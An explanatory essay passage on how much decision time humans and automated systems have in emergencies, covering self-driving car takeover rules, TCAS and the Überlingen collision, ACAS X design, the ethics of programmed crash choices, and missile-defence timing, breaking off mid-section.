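International rules now allow for a driver who is not watching the road. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h.

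When such a car approaches a situation it cannot handle, it must prompt the driver to take over, and the car must keep driving itself in the meantime. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Except after a severe fault, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre.

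The car has to deal with more sudden dangers itself. For example, it must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it if the time to collision is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the car must cope with anything over about 1.2 seconds. The regulation therefore gives emergencies of a second or two to the machine. It asks the driver only when there is more time, and the car has a default action if nobody answers.

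Ten seconds is slightly longer than the average of 8.65 in Liang and colleagues' review, but shorter than some studies recommend. It is also hard to provide, because a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in that time and has to identify the problem at least that far ahead. This is usually possible for the end of a motorway, but not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

Stopping in a motorway lane is risky, and stopping may be even riskier for other machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers can't rely on stopping as a car's designers can.

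UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which their working party on automated vehicles approved in January 2026. It relies heavily on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue with evidence that its system is safe enough. This allows for different kinds of vehicle, but it also gives more weight to the manufacturer's own estimate of how fast people respond.

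### How much time judgement needs

With less than about two seconds, a person can at best make a practised response to a danger they are already watching for. Between two and ten seconds, an alert person can carry out a familiar procedure if the signal is clear. A distracted person can usually get hold of the controls in that time, but often won't know enough to choose well between braking and swerving. Thirty seconds may still be too little for someone who has just woken up. These boundaries are rough and come largely from simulators, but they suggest that designers should not rely on a surprised operator's judgement in the first ten seconds.

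The clarity of the problem matters as much as the time available. US Airways 1549 landed on the Hudson about three and a half minutes after it hit the geese, so its crew had less time than the crew of Air France 447. But the US Airways crew had seen the birds and felt the engines fail, and their instruments were working. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours and still needed a newcomer to suggest closing the valve.

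Designers can therefore save operators time by making the problem easier to see. A light that showed the actual position of the valve at Three Mile Island might have saved most of those two hours. Training can also help if it is varied and unpredictable enough for people to practise recognising an emergency. Repeating the physical response helps less. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers who had practised takeovers regained control faster but were no better at looking where they needed to.

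Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing drivers better and keeping phones out of their hands when an urgent takeover is possible. They also want longer-range sensors and cars that warn one another of hazards, which would give drivers more time to take over.

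## Collision avoidance in the air, where machine and controller can disagree

A crew about to collide with another aircraft may get instructions from both an air traffic controller on the radio and a computer in the cockpit. If the instructions conflict, the crew has well under a minute to choose one and carry it out. Giving the operator the last word does not resolve the conflict, because the pilot and the controller are both operators and neither has all the information.

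The computer is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led regulators to require such a system on large aircraft. TCAS works independently of air traffic control because it has to catch controllers' mistakes as well as pilots'.

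### How TCAS works

1. TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft every five seconds, or every second if one becomes a threat. A transponder on the other aircraft replies with its altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes.
2. It estimates the time to closest approach, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 25 seconds.
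3. If that time and the predicted miss distance are short enough, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic"), which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend".
4. To choose between up and down, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent and compares the vertical separation each would produce. If both would produce enough, it prefers the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude.
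5. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation, which FAA slides put at 300 to 700 feet.
6. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange their choices over a data link, so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

TCAS never tells a crew to turn, partly because it measures the direction of the other aircraft poorly. Its projections always assume that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of g, so the designers had to make a judgement about people as well as aircraft. Inagaki places TCAS at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it suggests one action and leaves the pilot to take it.

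Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it. Katz and colleagues also report that the collision rate for airline jets fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, but better radar and procedures account for some of the drop.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute from the recorders:

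| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 | Captain disconnects the autopilot and descends | |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the "climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
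| 30 | | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 27 | | Pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died, 69 of them on the Tupolev.

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out the advisory twice, and for about three seconds the pilot seemed to be stopping the descent. Then the controller repeated his instruction. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was on their left. The crew had been following that aircraft on the TCAS display for more than a minute, and the commander had said that it was in sight. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

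The controller did not know that TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb, because the crew did not report it. He had noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation. The BFU blamed his employer for tolerating, for years, one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. It also found that the international rules on TCAS, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew had to choose between the controller's instruction and the TCAS instruction in a few seconds because the people who wrote the rules had not clearly settled which took priority.

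### Why partial obedience is worse

The crews could have avoided the collision if both had followed the advisories or both had followed the controller. By a rough calculation, a crew that waits five seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g and settles at 1,500 feet a minute climbs or descends about 740 feet in the 36 seconds between the advisories and the collision. The Tupolev actually descended about 1,100 feet. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so obeying him meant staying level.

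| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | About 1,500 feet | About 740 feet |
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | Collision | About 1,100 feet |

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. One of the mixed combinations was also safe, but neither crew could tell which combination it was in without knowing what the other had decided. A pilot who overrides stall protection can at least see what the aircraft does next, but overriding a coordinated advisory also defeats the plan that the other crew is relying on.

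It is therefore better for all crews to follow the same rule than for one crew to make a slightly better decision. That rule could be to follow either TCAS or the controller, but there are good reasons to prefer TCAS. It updates its measurements every second, and the two units coordinate their directions almost at once, whereas the controller's first instruction took nearly eight seconds to say. TCAS is also meant to catch controllers' errors, which it cannot do if crews ignore its advice whenever a controller contradicts it.

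The best argument for a rule that pilots obey the controller over the machine is that the controller may know about a third aircraft or a mountain. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL made an exception to obeying the machine for fundamentals such as hitting terrain. Conflicts with a third aircraft seem to be rare. In a EUROCONTROL study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found no advisory involving more than one threat in over nine million flight hours.

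Under current rules, the advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation authority FOCA, states that pilots must obey an advisory at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, written with EUROCONTROL, tells pilots to disconnect the autopilot, follow the advisory and immediately inform the controller if it requires them to deviate from their clearance. Inagaki notes that pilots may still disregard an advisory when they are certain it is wrong. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond takes responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft.

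Engineers also changed the software. At Überlingen, TCAS kept issuing a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing, although both were descending. It could have reversed the two advisories, but EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists flaws in the reversal logic of version 7.0, the European standard since 2000. According to an FAA booklet, version 7.1 improved reversals when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. It also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off, level off".

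### How often pilots obey

A rule for every crew works only if the crews follow it. Michalski and Drozdowski checked whether they did, using 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Of 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, they could assess 1,032. Crews followed 38% and did the opposite in 34%, by a strict test of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending at the required rate after eight seconds.

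The strict test is unfair to pilots. Even the ideal pilot in the designers' model needs slightly more than eight seconds to get from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft climbing fast when TCAS tells its crew to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, and the test counts that as an opposite response. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second test that allows for reaction time and the limit on acceleration:

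| Response after eight seconds | All advisories | "Climb" | "Descend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 55% | 30% | 34% |
| Too weak | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| None | 9% | 24% | 23% |
| Opposite | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Excessive | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Truly opposite responses like the Tupolev's are therefore rare, but weak responses are common. Crews in level flight did worst. Of the 38 who received a "climb" or "descend" advisory, two followed it properly and 24 showed no response after eight seconds. The radar could register an advisory up to four seconds late, so the exact timing is uncertain, but extra time did not help much. Crews met or exceeded the required rate of climb or descent in only 25 of the 81 "climb" and "descend" advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds.

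In close encounters, aircraft passed farther apart vertically, on average, when crews followed the advisory. For "descend" advisories, the gap averaged 393 feet when crews followed them and 250 feet when they did not respond. For "climb" advisories, the averages were 625 and 297 feet. These averages come from as few as two cases, and they don't show what would have happened if the crews that didn't respond had obeyed.

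### Why they don't

The radar study did not look into reasons. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15% of advisories. In 45% of those cases, they said the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. The 15% is much lower than the radar figures suggest, perhaps because pilots who respond weakly believe they have complied.

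Seeing another aircraft is a weaker reason for not following a collision avoidance advisory than it seems. The pilot may be looking at a different aircraft, or may misjudge its height at night, as the Tupolev's navigator did. Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time, so sightings can't fully explain why pilots don't comply.

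Needless alerts probably matter too. About two-thirds of the advisories in the radar study told crews to level off, typically because an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude while another flew 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The pilot already intends to level off, but TCAS projects only the aircraft's present path. Many pilots are thought to wait and level off at the assigned altitude. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) argues that frequent false alarms, combined with pilots' own goals, make this sort of behaviour predictable, and that designers were wrong to assume pilots always respond in the same way. Each pilot may be right about a particular alert, but the habit makes the system less reliable for everyone.

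Training is also uneven. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise advisories that take them through the other aircraft's altitude only about 30% of the time, although these advisories are among the most demanding.

### Letting the autopilot obey

Airbus responded by having the autopilot on its A380 and A350 follow the advisory, climbing or descending without any action by the pilot. 50SkyShades reports that Airbus did this partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. The crew can still disconnect the autopilot, but if they hesitate, the aircraft follows the advisory. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, which addresses one reason pilots distrust them.

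Automatic flying may not solve the problem completely. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots in an experiment complied fully in 68% of runs. When the advisories were flown automatically, full compliance rose, but the share of time spent in compliance fell sharply for climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have stepped in because flying towards another aircraft's altitude feels wrong. The study's training programme also improved compliance.

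### ACAS X and the cost of an alert

Engineers struggled to reduce needless alerts in TCAS because its logic consists of many if-then rules, and changing one can affect both the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For its successor, ACAS X, the designers decide how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the rules.

They assign a very high cost to a collision and lower costs to a needless alert, a reversal and other things they want to avoid. They also supply probabilities for how the aircraft will move. For each state s, meaning a combination of distances, speeds and any advisory already given, the computer finds the action a with the lowest expected cost:

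V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here c is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability that it leads to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest expected cost from there on. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. It does this calculation long before the flight and stores the results. In the air, ACAS X estimates which states the aircraft might be in, weights them by their probability and uses the stored results.

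A much smaller example with invented numbers shows how the penalty for a needless alert affects when to alert. Suppose the danger is real with probability p, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000, and a needless alert carries a penalty of N. If the danger is real, an alert now leaves a 5% chance of collision. Waiting five seconds shows for certain whether the danger is real, but an alert given then leaves a 15% chance. The expected penalty is 1,500p for waiting and 500p + (1 − p)N for alerting now.

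| Seconds to closest approach | Chance that danger is real | Cost of waiting | Cost of alerting now, N = 40 | Cost of alerting now, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 30 | 49 | 206 |
| 35 | 5% | 75 | **63** | 215 |
| 30 | 10% | 150 | **86** | 230 |
| 25 | 25% | 375 | **155** | **275** |

The bold figures show where alerting carries a lower penalty than waiting. The system alerts 35 seconds before closest approach when N is 40, but waits until 25 seconds when N is 200. The alert comes later because the designers changed their view of how much a needless alert matters, not because they changed a rule about timing.

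The penalty for a reversal works in the same way. If switching from "climb" to "descend" would cut the chance of collision from 3% to 1%, it lowers the expected collision penalty by 200, so the system should switch if the reversal penalty is 100 but not if it is 300. A high reversal penalty stops advisories from flipping repeatedly and confusing the crew. It also makes the system slower to reverse an advisory when a crew has gone the wrong way, as one did at Überlingen.

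So ACAS X still follows a programmed priority, written as a set of numerical penalties. Someone has to decide how many needless alerts to accept to prevent one collision, and the answer depends on pilots, because they may learn to ignore a system that alerts too often. Auto-GCAS's designers made a similar judgement when they ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding the ground.

### Washington, January 2025

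*AIRHILT* (2025) notes that the designers of TCAS deliberately suppressed resolution advisories at low altitude. An aircraft about to land has little room to descend, and the traffic around an airport would set off many needless alerts.

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet was approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport when the controller asked its crew to accept a different runway (NTSB, 2026). A US Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board.

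The jet's TCAS worked as designed but issued no resolution advisory because the jet was too low, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The system could still issue a traffic advisory, but pilots learn not to manoeuvre on that alone, according to an NTSB (2026) presentation. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerts. Its crew missed part of an instruction to pass behind the jet because another transmission blocked it. They were wearing night-vision goggles, believed they had the jet in sight and were flying above the published altitude for their route. When pilots ignore an advisory, the reason they give most often is that they believed they had the other aircraft in sight.

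NTSB investigators thought that newer versions of ACAS X could have significantly reduced the risk of a collision. AvBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* reports that one of these versions would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react instead of about one. If the pilots had taken the standard five seconds to respond and then accelerated at a quarter of g for the remaining three, they would have moved the jet about 36 feet. That might have been enough, but only if they had responded that quickly, and many of the European crews were slower.

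The low-altitude cut-off works like a penalty on alerts so high that no risk of collision can outweigh it. ACAS X lets designers set that penalty more finely, but an alert at that height still leaves a crew very little time or room. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the Federal Aviation Administration, and they go well beyond cockpit equipment. According to AVweb, the probable cause was that a helicopter route ran close to a runway's approach path without procedures to keep the traffic apart, and that several organisations had failed to act on known risks. Unlike a crew responding to a low-altitude alert, the people responsible for that route had years in which they could have moved it.

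## Whether choices between lives may be programmed in advance

The designers of ACAS X set the penalty for a collision without regard to who was on board. The designers of a self-driving car may have to consider a harder case, in which the car can't avoid a crash and each way of steering would hit a different person. A human driver in that position has about a second and reacts by reflex, while the designers have years to make a decision that applies to every car they sell.

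### Reflex and premeditation

The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) that how long someone has to decide should affect how people judge the result. A startled driver who swerves round an animal and kills a family in the oncoming lane is unlikely to be prosecuted for that alone, because the driver acted without forethought or malice. A programmer may have made the same choice a year or more earlier, without that pressure. Lin thinks others could see the death as premeditated homicide if she knew her code could cause it, or as gross negligence if she hadn't realised.

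In one of his examples, a car has stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit it from behind, which would probably give the occupant no more than whiplash. The car follows a rule for avoiding rear-end collisions and turns right, out of the way. The truck carries on through the junction and kills two of the children. A panicking driver might have done the same. The rule would be right in most such cases, so a programmer could easily write it without thinking of anyone in front of the car.

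The argument that the programmer lacks the driver's excuse is convincing. People forgive the driver because he had to decide under pressure, without saying that he chose correctly. The programmer isn't under that pressure, so she needs to show that her choice was right. The charge of homicide is less convincing. A murderer usually has a victim in mind, but the programmer doesn't know who will be on the road or whether the situation will ever arise. She is more like an official who sets a speed limit knowing that some people will die in crashes at that speed. People don't call the official a murderer, but they can reasonably ask for the official's reasons.

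A programmed rule can also change how people behave. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car programmed to minimise harm would hit that rider. Lin objects that this penalises people for being careful and might persuade some riders to stop wearing helmets. Riders might have a reason to do so if they knew every car followed this rule, whereas one driver's swerve would give them none.

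Lin also worries about consent. In one scenario, a car on a cliff road meets a school bus carrying 28 children and a driver. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and kill its one occupant. If each of the 30 people in the two vehicles has a one in three chance of dying in the collision, braking kills ten people on average, compared with one if the car leaves the road. The expected number of deaths is the same for both options when the chance is one in 30. A driver might choose to die for the children, but Lin thinks it is quite different for a machine to make that choice for someone who never knew it was possible.

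### Differences from the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may divert it. Most also think it would be wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley, although that too would kill one person and save five. Philosophers have spent decades trying to explain the difference.

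Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that this literature is a poor guide to programming cars. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, restates their three reasons:

- A trolley case contains only a few morally relevant facts, while engineers have to deal with everything on a real road.
- It sets aside moral and legal responsibility, which is central to traffic accidents.
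- It assumes that everyone knows what each choice will lead to, while engineers have only probabilities.

The second difference affects who should bear the risk. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both think a person whose recklessness caused the danger may fairly bear more of it. In the trolley problem, by contrast, the people on the tracks are all equally innocent.

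The third can reverse the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that swerving has a 20% chance of killing one pedestrian, while braking in the lane has a 5% chance of killing each of three. Braking would cause fewer deaths on average (0.15, against 0.2 for swerving), but anyone who treated this as a trolley case would swerve to save the three.

Geoff Keeling defends the comparison by pointing out that physicists learn from an ideal gas although no real gas behaves exactly like one. An imaginary dilemma can likewise help people work out what they care about. This is a good reason to discuss it, but an engineer would still have to estimate the probabilities before using the answer.

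### The German rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others to draw up guidelines for automated driving. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 7 requires designers to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew of exceptions, such as hitting a tanker, which could cause an oil spill. It kept the rule because existing technology could apply it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

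According to Rule 8, choices between one life and another depend on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so they can't be standardised or programmed in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Under German law, a driver who killed one person to save several would have acted unlawfully, but a court might decide afterwards that the driver was not culpable. The commission argued that engineers can't readily turn such a judgement into a general rule beforehand. It wanted a public agency to study real accidents and collect the lessons.

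Rule 9 has four parts. Cars must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They must not offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, because a car programmed to reduce the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person instead of five. The commission replied that nobody knows in advance who that person will be. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

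Suppose six people are in danger, five in one place and one in another, and each is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. If the car always spares the larger group, everyone's chance of dying falls from five in six to one in six, so all six would have reason to accept the rule in advance. But if the five are usually car passengers and the one is usually a pedestrian on the pavement, the rule moves risk onto people who walk. The commission's argument applies only if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally, which this rule would not do in that case.

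The commission didn't fully resolve the conflict. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save others, and its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them.

### What the 2021 law requires

Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect in July 2021, almost unchanged from the government bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

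1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm is unavoidable, it considers the importance of what is at stake and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The law therefore adopts rule 7 and the first part of rule 9. It omits the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for people who had no part in creating the risk. A 2022 decree restored some of that protection by forbidding cars to put their occupants' safety above other people's. This addressed a controversy from 2016, when a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. After a public outcry, he said people had taken his remarks out of context.

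The law and rule 8 are compatible if rule 8 means only that no program for choosing between lives will be beyond criticism. They conflict if it means that nobody should write such a program, because the law requires a system that reduces harm, with no exception for choices between lives. The law also doesn't specify whether the number of people counts, so engineers still have to make the choice that most troubled the commission. A manufacturer whose cars spare the larger group can cite the duty to reduce harm, and one whose cars ignore numbers can cite the commission's ban on offsetting.

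The law is clearer about who has authority over the car. A person called the technical supervisor can switch off the autonomous function from a distance at any time, which makes the car put itself into a safe state. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it suggests a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must put itself into the safe state. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, so the law doesn't rely on a person to act in the last second before a crash.

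### Asking the public

If experts can't agree, designers might ask the people who will share the road with these cars. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2016. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%. Yet people preferred to buy a car that would protect them. They rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 59 out of 100 if the government did not require such sacrifices and 21 if it did.

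Edmond Awad, working with the same three researchers and others, then built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors pairs of cartoon crashes and asked which one the car should choose. The crashes varied in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, sex and apparent social status, and whether they were crossing legally. In 2018 the team published an analysis of about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The results varied between countries, for instance in how strongly people favoured the young.

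The researchers argue that self-driving cars can save lives only if people accept them, so designers need to know what the public thinks. The figures on buying cars support this. A rule that saved a few lives in dilemmas could lead to more deaths than it prevented if it put people off buying a safer car.

Surveys can help predict how people will react to the way self-driving cars are programmed, but it is much harder to use them to decide what a car should do. Nyholm points out that few people have any experience of self-driving cars, so their opinions may change, and that the surveys record preferences without asking for reasons. People's answers can also be inconsistent, as when they want everyone else's car to minimise harm but their own to protect its owner. No rule can satisfy both preferences for everyone.

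The philosopher John Harris objected that societies should settle matters of life and death through moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country. The website also had the same weakness as the trolley problem, because it showed people exactly who would die.

Even a perfect survey might find a preference that would be unlawful to follow. A car that followed the preference for the young would break both rule 9 and the German law. Lin reaches a similar conclusion about a choice between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman, citing an engineers' code of ethics that forbids discrimination by age.

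### Letting owners choose

Another proposal is to let the person in the car decide. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor suggested an "ethical knob" that the car's user could set according to how much weight they give their own safety and other people's. Jason Millar similarly argued that a car should act on its owner's moral outlook. Someone who is in danger would then make the choice, which answers Lin's worry about a car that sacrifices its occupant without consent.

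But the owner can consent only to risks to himself. If he turns the knob towards his own safety, the risk falls on people outside, who have not been asked. The owner also sets the knob without knowing what the emergency will be, like a pilot who approves an automatic action before take-off.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that it is in people's own interest for all cars to have the same setting. Suppose each dilemma sets one occupant against three other people, and everyone is equally likely to be any of the four. A person in a dilemma has a one in four chance of dying if all cars minimise harm, but a three in four chance if all cars protect their occupants. However, a person's own setting affects their safety only when they are the occupant, and then the selfish setting is always safer. Each owner therefore has a reason to choose it whatever the others do, and everyone ends up in more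 danger. The surveys suggest that many real buyers would choose the selfish setting.

The example assumes that people care only about their own survival. Some would choose to protect others, especially if their neighbours could see the setting. Nyholm reports that Lin called free choice a "terrible idea" because some owners might choose whom to protect by race, which is a different objection. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets limits and owners may choose to be more altruistic within them. This avoids the selfish result, but a parent who chose the more altruistic setting might also be choosing it for the children in the car.

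### Speed and distance

Several philosophers and engineers think this debate focuses on the wrong decisions. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that a car going too fast to avoid a crash probably can't make a meaningful choice between victims in the time left. Davnall's *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) argues from vehicle dynamics that the best response in real cases is an emergency stop.

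Part of the reason is that braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. In a simple model, the squares of the two forces can't add up to more than the square of the total grip. A car using 60% of its grip to turn can use at most 80% for braking, so it hits whatever is in its new path at a higher speed. Braking in a straight line also makes a skid less likely.

Lin notes that steering round an obstacle may be safer than braking hard when the road is wet or a truck is following too closely. A car therefore needs more than one response, but it can usually choose between them without comparing the people it might hit.

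Rare cases may still add up. If a true dilemma arose once in every billion miles, an invented figure, self-driving cars covering the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year would meet about 3,000 a year, too many for designers to ignore. But a car's software sets its speed and its distance from other people on every journey, and those settings affect far more crashes. The transport engineer Noah Goodall therefore wants designers to treat the problem as one of managing risk. When a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, for example, every extra inch of room for the cyclist slightly increases the risk of touching the lorry.

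On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The company estimated, using a computer model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

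The car had no choice between victims, and braking was plainly right. It is harder to say whether the car should have been doing 17 mph. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance travelled, and here it fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253, before the impact. A car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped in time from just under 16 mph. From 25 mph, it would have hit the child at about 19 mph.

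Waymo's comparison starts from the moment the child appeared, so it tests the car's reaction but not its earlier speed. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars outside a school might already have slowed down. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for those surroundings. Waymo's engineers had to decide in advance how much the car should slow down for a child who might be there but usually isn't. Slower cars would injure fewer children but delay everyone else, and that choice can affect who gets hurt even if no dilemma arises.

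### Whether designers can decline to choose

TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Taken literally, this is impossible, because a car that is about to crash will brake, steer or carry on, and its programming determines which. A car can injure someone without using a rule that ranks people, as the Cruise car did when it dragged a pedestrian.

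Designers could have the car choose at random. Lin dislikes this because it ignores possible reasons for preferring one outcome. A random choice treats two people equally when nothing relevant separates them, but it makes the car harder for people nearby to predict. Handing control back to the driver doesn't avoid the choice either, since the driver may need many seconds to understand what is happening.

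Some philosophers see a moral difference between killing people and letting them die, but this doesn't favour programming a self-driving car to stay on course, because the car is the source of the danger and kills someone whether it swerves or not. The difference could matter when a driver is about to hit five people and an automatic system seizes the wheel, saving them but killing someone else, because without the system the driver would have caused the deaths. In the original trolley case, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, the decision-maker is the driver of the tram, who is much closer to a self-driving car than the bystander at the switch is.

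But designers can choose not to rank people. They can program the car to brake as hard as it safely can and stay in its lane unless it has a clear path, regardless of who is in front of it. This is still a programmed priority, because it favours people on the pavement over people in the road. It is easier to defend than a ranking, since it matches what road users already expect and follows the commission's rule about people who took no part in creating the risk. It also doesn't require the car to estimate anyone's age in a fraction of a second.

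A rule that forbids cars to distinguish people by age might still treat people unequally. If a car's sensors detect adults sooner than small children, it will brake later for the children, although nobody programmed it to value them less. Engineers may therefore need to take age into account when they test the car.

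## Weapons that must fire within seconds

A car's designers can decline to rank people, but a weapon is built to hit a target. Armed forces have mostly left the choice of that target to a person. For more than 40 years, the main exception has been defence against missiles, which can arrive before a crew has identified them.

### The time available to a ship

An anti-ship missile can fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar. The radar first sees it at a distance, in kilometres, of roughly

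d = 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 16 metres up sees a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 km away. A missile just under the speed of sound covers that distance in about 82 seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound in about 36.

The ship can't use all of those 36 seconds. Suppose its interceptor averages 800 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 2 km away. It must then leave within 31 seconds of the missile appearing. If the crew want time for a second shot, and need five seconds to see that the first has missed, the first interceptor must leave within about 17 seconds. An enemy can also fire several missiles at once. A crew who took five seconds over each would decide about the fourth after 20 seconds, too late for a second shot at it.

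Holding fire can be fatal too. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire. The frigate carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at missiles by itself, but it was on standby.

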